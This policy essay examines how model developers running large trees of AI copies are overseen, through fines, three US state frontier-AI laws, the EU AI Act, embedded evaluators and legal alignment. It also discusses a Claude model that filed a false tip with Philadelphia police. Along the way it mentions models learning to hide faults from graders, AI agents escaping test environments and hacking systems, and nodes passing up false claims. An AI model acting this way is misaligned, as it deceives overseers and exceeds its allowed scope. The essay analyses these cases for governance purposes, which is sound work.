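A firm's safety record belongs to the whole firm, including its head office, and the equivalent here is the developer and its tree together. The developer's supervision is therefore an internal check, much like a compliance office, even though the developer is outside the tree. It should work well against failures that embarrass or endanger the developer, but badly against a plan that makes money for the developer at somebody else's expense. Only customers, courts, regulators, reporters and employees willing to talk to them can restrain the developer and its tree from outside.

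### Why fining the developer does not deter a node

Suppose a node passes a false claim up the tree, the tree's answer causes an accident, and a court fines the developer. The fine cannot deter the node, which had nothing to lose and stopped running long before the trial. In Becker's terms, only the developer can weigh the gain against the expected penalty.

A fine can still change what the developer builds, because the developer decides how many nodes review each answer, whether the tree keeps its messages, and who may read them. Suppose better review and record-keeping cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. If each failure leads to a $1 million fine, these precautions save an average of $10,000 a year in fines, and a developer that considers only fines will skip them. If the fine is $300 million, they save an average of $3 million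 a year, and the same developer will take them. But if outsiders discover only half of the failures, the average saving falls to $1.5 million, which is less than the precautions cost.

The developer can also retrain the model, which changes how later nodes behave without threatening any of them. This helps even with honest mistakes, which no threat could prevent. But retraining improves only what the developer can measure, and a model that has learned to get high scores from its grader may become better at hiding faults from the developer's tests.

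### Three American state laws

Three US states have laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That law takes effect on the same day as New York's and is the only one of the three to require independent audits.

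The laws share most of their definitions. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Duties for models used only inside the developer |
|---|---|---|
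| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Cover internal use in the framework; send the state confidential risk summaries; report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | The same, on a schedule the state has to accept |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that one occurred | The same, with a yearly audit of the framework and related duties from 2028 |

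All three laws therefore cover a tree that the developer uses only internally, but less thoroughly than one on sale. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a risk report before it deploys a model, which the bill defines as making the model available to a third party. The developer doesn't have to publish this report before using a tree internally. Instead, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

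Lawmakers weakened several of these provisions before passing the bill. An analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that exempted risk assessments for internal models from public disclosure, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's full text in a database of AI laws, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish or report what it should, misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. That is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to owe it, and the fine does not depend on how much harm the model did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million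 for later ones. Ordinary lawsuits over an accident could cost far more, but somebody would first have to trace the accident to the tree.

The definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. Under these laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event. The risk must also come from a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaping control. Critical safety incidents include harm from such a risk, deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

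Suppose a tree recommends a tunnel through bad ground, the city builds it, and 60 people die when it collapses. The collapse would probably not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody made a weapon and the tree neither escaped nor committed a crime. The laws would also be unlikely to cover a hospital program that misses patients because no node tested the whole program. They target misuse and loss of control, but a tree of honest copies most typically fails through bad advice and neglect.

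The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves another gap because its definition covers the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning, but does not mention the computing used to run it. A developer could run a million copies of a model just below the threshold, and the size of the tree would not bring the model under the law. Repeated rounds of distillation would probably count toward the threshold, since distillation is training.

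Unlike HCH, a tree built in practice would have employees who can talk to outsiders. California bars developers from punishing employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. That rule does not cover an engineer who reads a tree's messages for some other purpose, although older state law protects employees in general when they report violations.

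The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds outside auditors, who may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

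But in Illinois the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor might not get next year's contract. Auditors in Gujarat became much more honest only under a scheme that stopped plants from choosing or paying them. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its new oversight office, so no developer can punish the office by taking its business elsewhere. The Illinois audit also mainly covers procedures. An auditor could confirm that a developer did everything it promised in its framework and never test whether the tree's answers are safe.

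### The European Commission

The European Commission has more power over developers than the American states do. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's AI Act has, since 2 August, let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a global turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

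The Commission's authority over in-house trees is weaker, because the Act's duties for models apply mainly to those that a provider places on the European market. A recital, an introductory passage that guides how courts read the Act, excludes a provider's own model only if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A tree that helps a developer do research might qualify, while one that runs part of a product probably would not. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers tests in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other systems.

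Europe has large penalties but uncertain access to in-house systems, while the American states have some access but small penalties. Neither is as strong a check as an inspector who can enter a factory unannounced and shut it down.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out a form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to the site's records, the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

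Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Most of the delay seems to have come before anyone at Anthropic knew. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a report that the company discovered the incident more than two months after it happened. If so, at least 62 of the 81 days passed before discovery.

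A strict reporting deadline would therefore have helped little. Even if Anthropic had told the police within 72 hours of finding out, the police would have waited more than two months to hear from it. The three state laws would not have required a report, because the tip injured nobody and did not fit the other definitions of a critical safety incident. All the deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has fewer to report. DuPont had a similar reason not to study its own chemicals.

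The tip left a trace outside the company, in police records, but the police found it only after Anthropic told them. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes report its own model, but not that outsiders would have caught the incident on their own. Anthropic also notified the other government agencies affected by similar incidents, briefed the White House, and said it was changing how it trains its models. No node or model was penalized, but later models may behave differently.

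A self-contained tree could not have sent the tip because it has no access to websites. But its mistakes would also leave no evidence for a police department to find.

### How much a tree can do in 72 hours

A deadline that suits a chemical company may be slow for a tree. Call the work that a person could do in eight hours a node-day. Take the tree of 88,573 nodes described earlier, which has ten levels below the root, and make four assumptions:

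1. Each node does one node-day of work.
2. Nodes above the bottom spend half of it splitting their question and half combining the answers.
3. The developer has enough computers to run a whole level at once, day and night.
4. The tree finishes one question before it starts the next.

A question needs ten half-days to travel down, one day at the bottom and ten half-days to come back up, or 11 node-days in sequence. If nodes work at human speed, that takes 88 hours. If they work eight times faster, it takes 11 hours, and the tree finishes six questions in 72 hours:

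6 × 88,573 = 531,438 node-days.

A person working 250 days a year would need about 2,100 years to do as much. The table compares California's deadline with the delay in Philadelphia.

| Period | Finished at human speed | Finished at eight times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Nothing | 6 questions, 531,000 node-days |
| 15 days | 4 questions, 354,000 node-days | 32 questions, 2.8 million node-days |
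| 81 days | 22 questions, 1.9 million node-days | 176 questions, 15.6 million node-days |

Almost all of this work could be harmless, but later questions build on earlier answers, so a mistake in one answer can affect the next six before the state hears of it. This can happen even if the developer notices the mistake at once and reports it just before the deadline. If the tree worked at human speed, the state would hear of the mistake before the tree had finished one more question. A fast tree would give governments less time than slow-moving companies do.

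The volume also limits how much an inspector can read. If every node writes 100 words, six questions produce about 53 million words. The inspector would need software, and probably other AI models, to search them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let such tools follow what a model is doing and thinking are weakening.

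### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside experts who work in the developer's offices could learn about a problem much sooner. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes such evaluators in a plan for slower AI development and would give them access like that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes writing the idea into law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Amodei reports that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

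For a tree, such evaluators would mostly solve the problem of access. They could read messages between nodes before the developer deleted them, and study an in-house tree that no customer sees. They could also ask employees which warnings the root had ignored. But access alone would not make them an external check. If the developer can choose, pay and dismiss them, they resemble the old auditors in Gujarat. They also need to be able to report a bad finding to someone with the power to act on it.

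Amodei suggests limiting self-improvement by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. If each round of amplification and distillation produced a much stronger model, the wait would allow only four to six rounds a year and give evaluators time to examine each model before its answers trained the next. A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, so the rule would have to count their combined effect.

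Amodei also relies on competition. New recruits who choose Anthropic for a safety practice are encouraged to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Job candidates are a kind of external check, since a developer needs them but does not control them. But they can reward only the practices they hear about, and they would not hear about most of what happens in an in-house tree.

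The political communication scholar Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Responding to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November plan partly answers this objection because it proposes legislation instead of relying on companies' promises. However, a developer that helps write the law can still influence who the evaluators are and what they may disclose. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain.

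Both criticisms concern independence, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that independence matters. Evaluators appointed and paid by a public body, and free to report to it without the developer's permission, would be a much stronger check than evaluators invited by the developer. Even the legal protection of invited evaluators is doubtful under California's law, because its special whistleblower safeguards cover employees, and lawmakers removed contractors from them.

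### Law as a restraint and as a teacher

Legal scholars have asked whether the law could restrain AI agents themselves as well as their developers. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that agents that act in the world become subjects of law in practice, whatever their legal status. Kolt imagines a founder who uses AI agents instead of staff. One agent collects data from websites and may break their terms of use. Another designs a product. A third prepares a forecast for investors and may commit what would be fraud if a person did it. Kolt notes that an agent is not a legal person and that it may be hard to hold the founder responsible.

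An agent can be a subject of law in Kolt's sense, meaning that its conduct can comply with the law or violate it, even if no penalty can affect it. A node could therefore break the law when the tree contains no one a court could punish. Kolt's point makes this problem more troubling rather than solving it.

Kolt also expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce law. This could help governments keep up with a fast tree. But if a regulator uses a developer's own model to review that developer's reports, it may miss the same problems that the tree's nodes miss. The check would still be legally external, and the regulator could still impose a fine, but it would be less likely to find grounds for one.

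In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues that scholars have focused too much on law as an umpire that calls fouls. Law can also be a coach, because a model can learn from statutes and court decisions, which contain centuries of solutions to the problem of getting one party to act properly for another. In Boeglin's example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. ChatGPT would learn from agency law to serve the user instead of picking the room that pays its developer the highest commission, and from criminal law not to get a cheaper room by blackmailing the hotel's owner.

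A self-contained tree has no outside judge, but its nodes can still apply what they learned from the law to every question. Boeglin's approach is therefore one of the few legal restraints that could work between nodes while the tree is running. It is an internal check, like the imagined spectator that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose, but it draws on written rules and decided cases instead of a prediction of what a community would condemn.

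Splitting the work makes this coaching less effective. A single agent considering blackmail would see the whole plan. In a tree, one node might have to find out what the hotel's owner most wants to keep private, and another to draft a firm request for a discount. Each task could be lawful, and only the node that combined them could recognize the crime.
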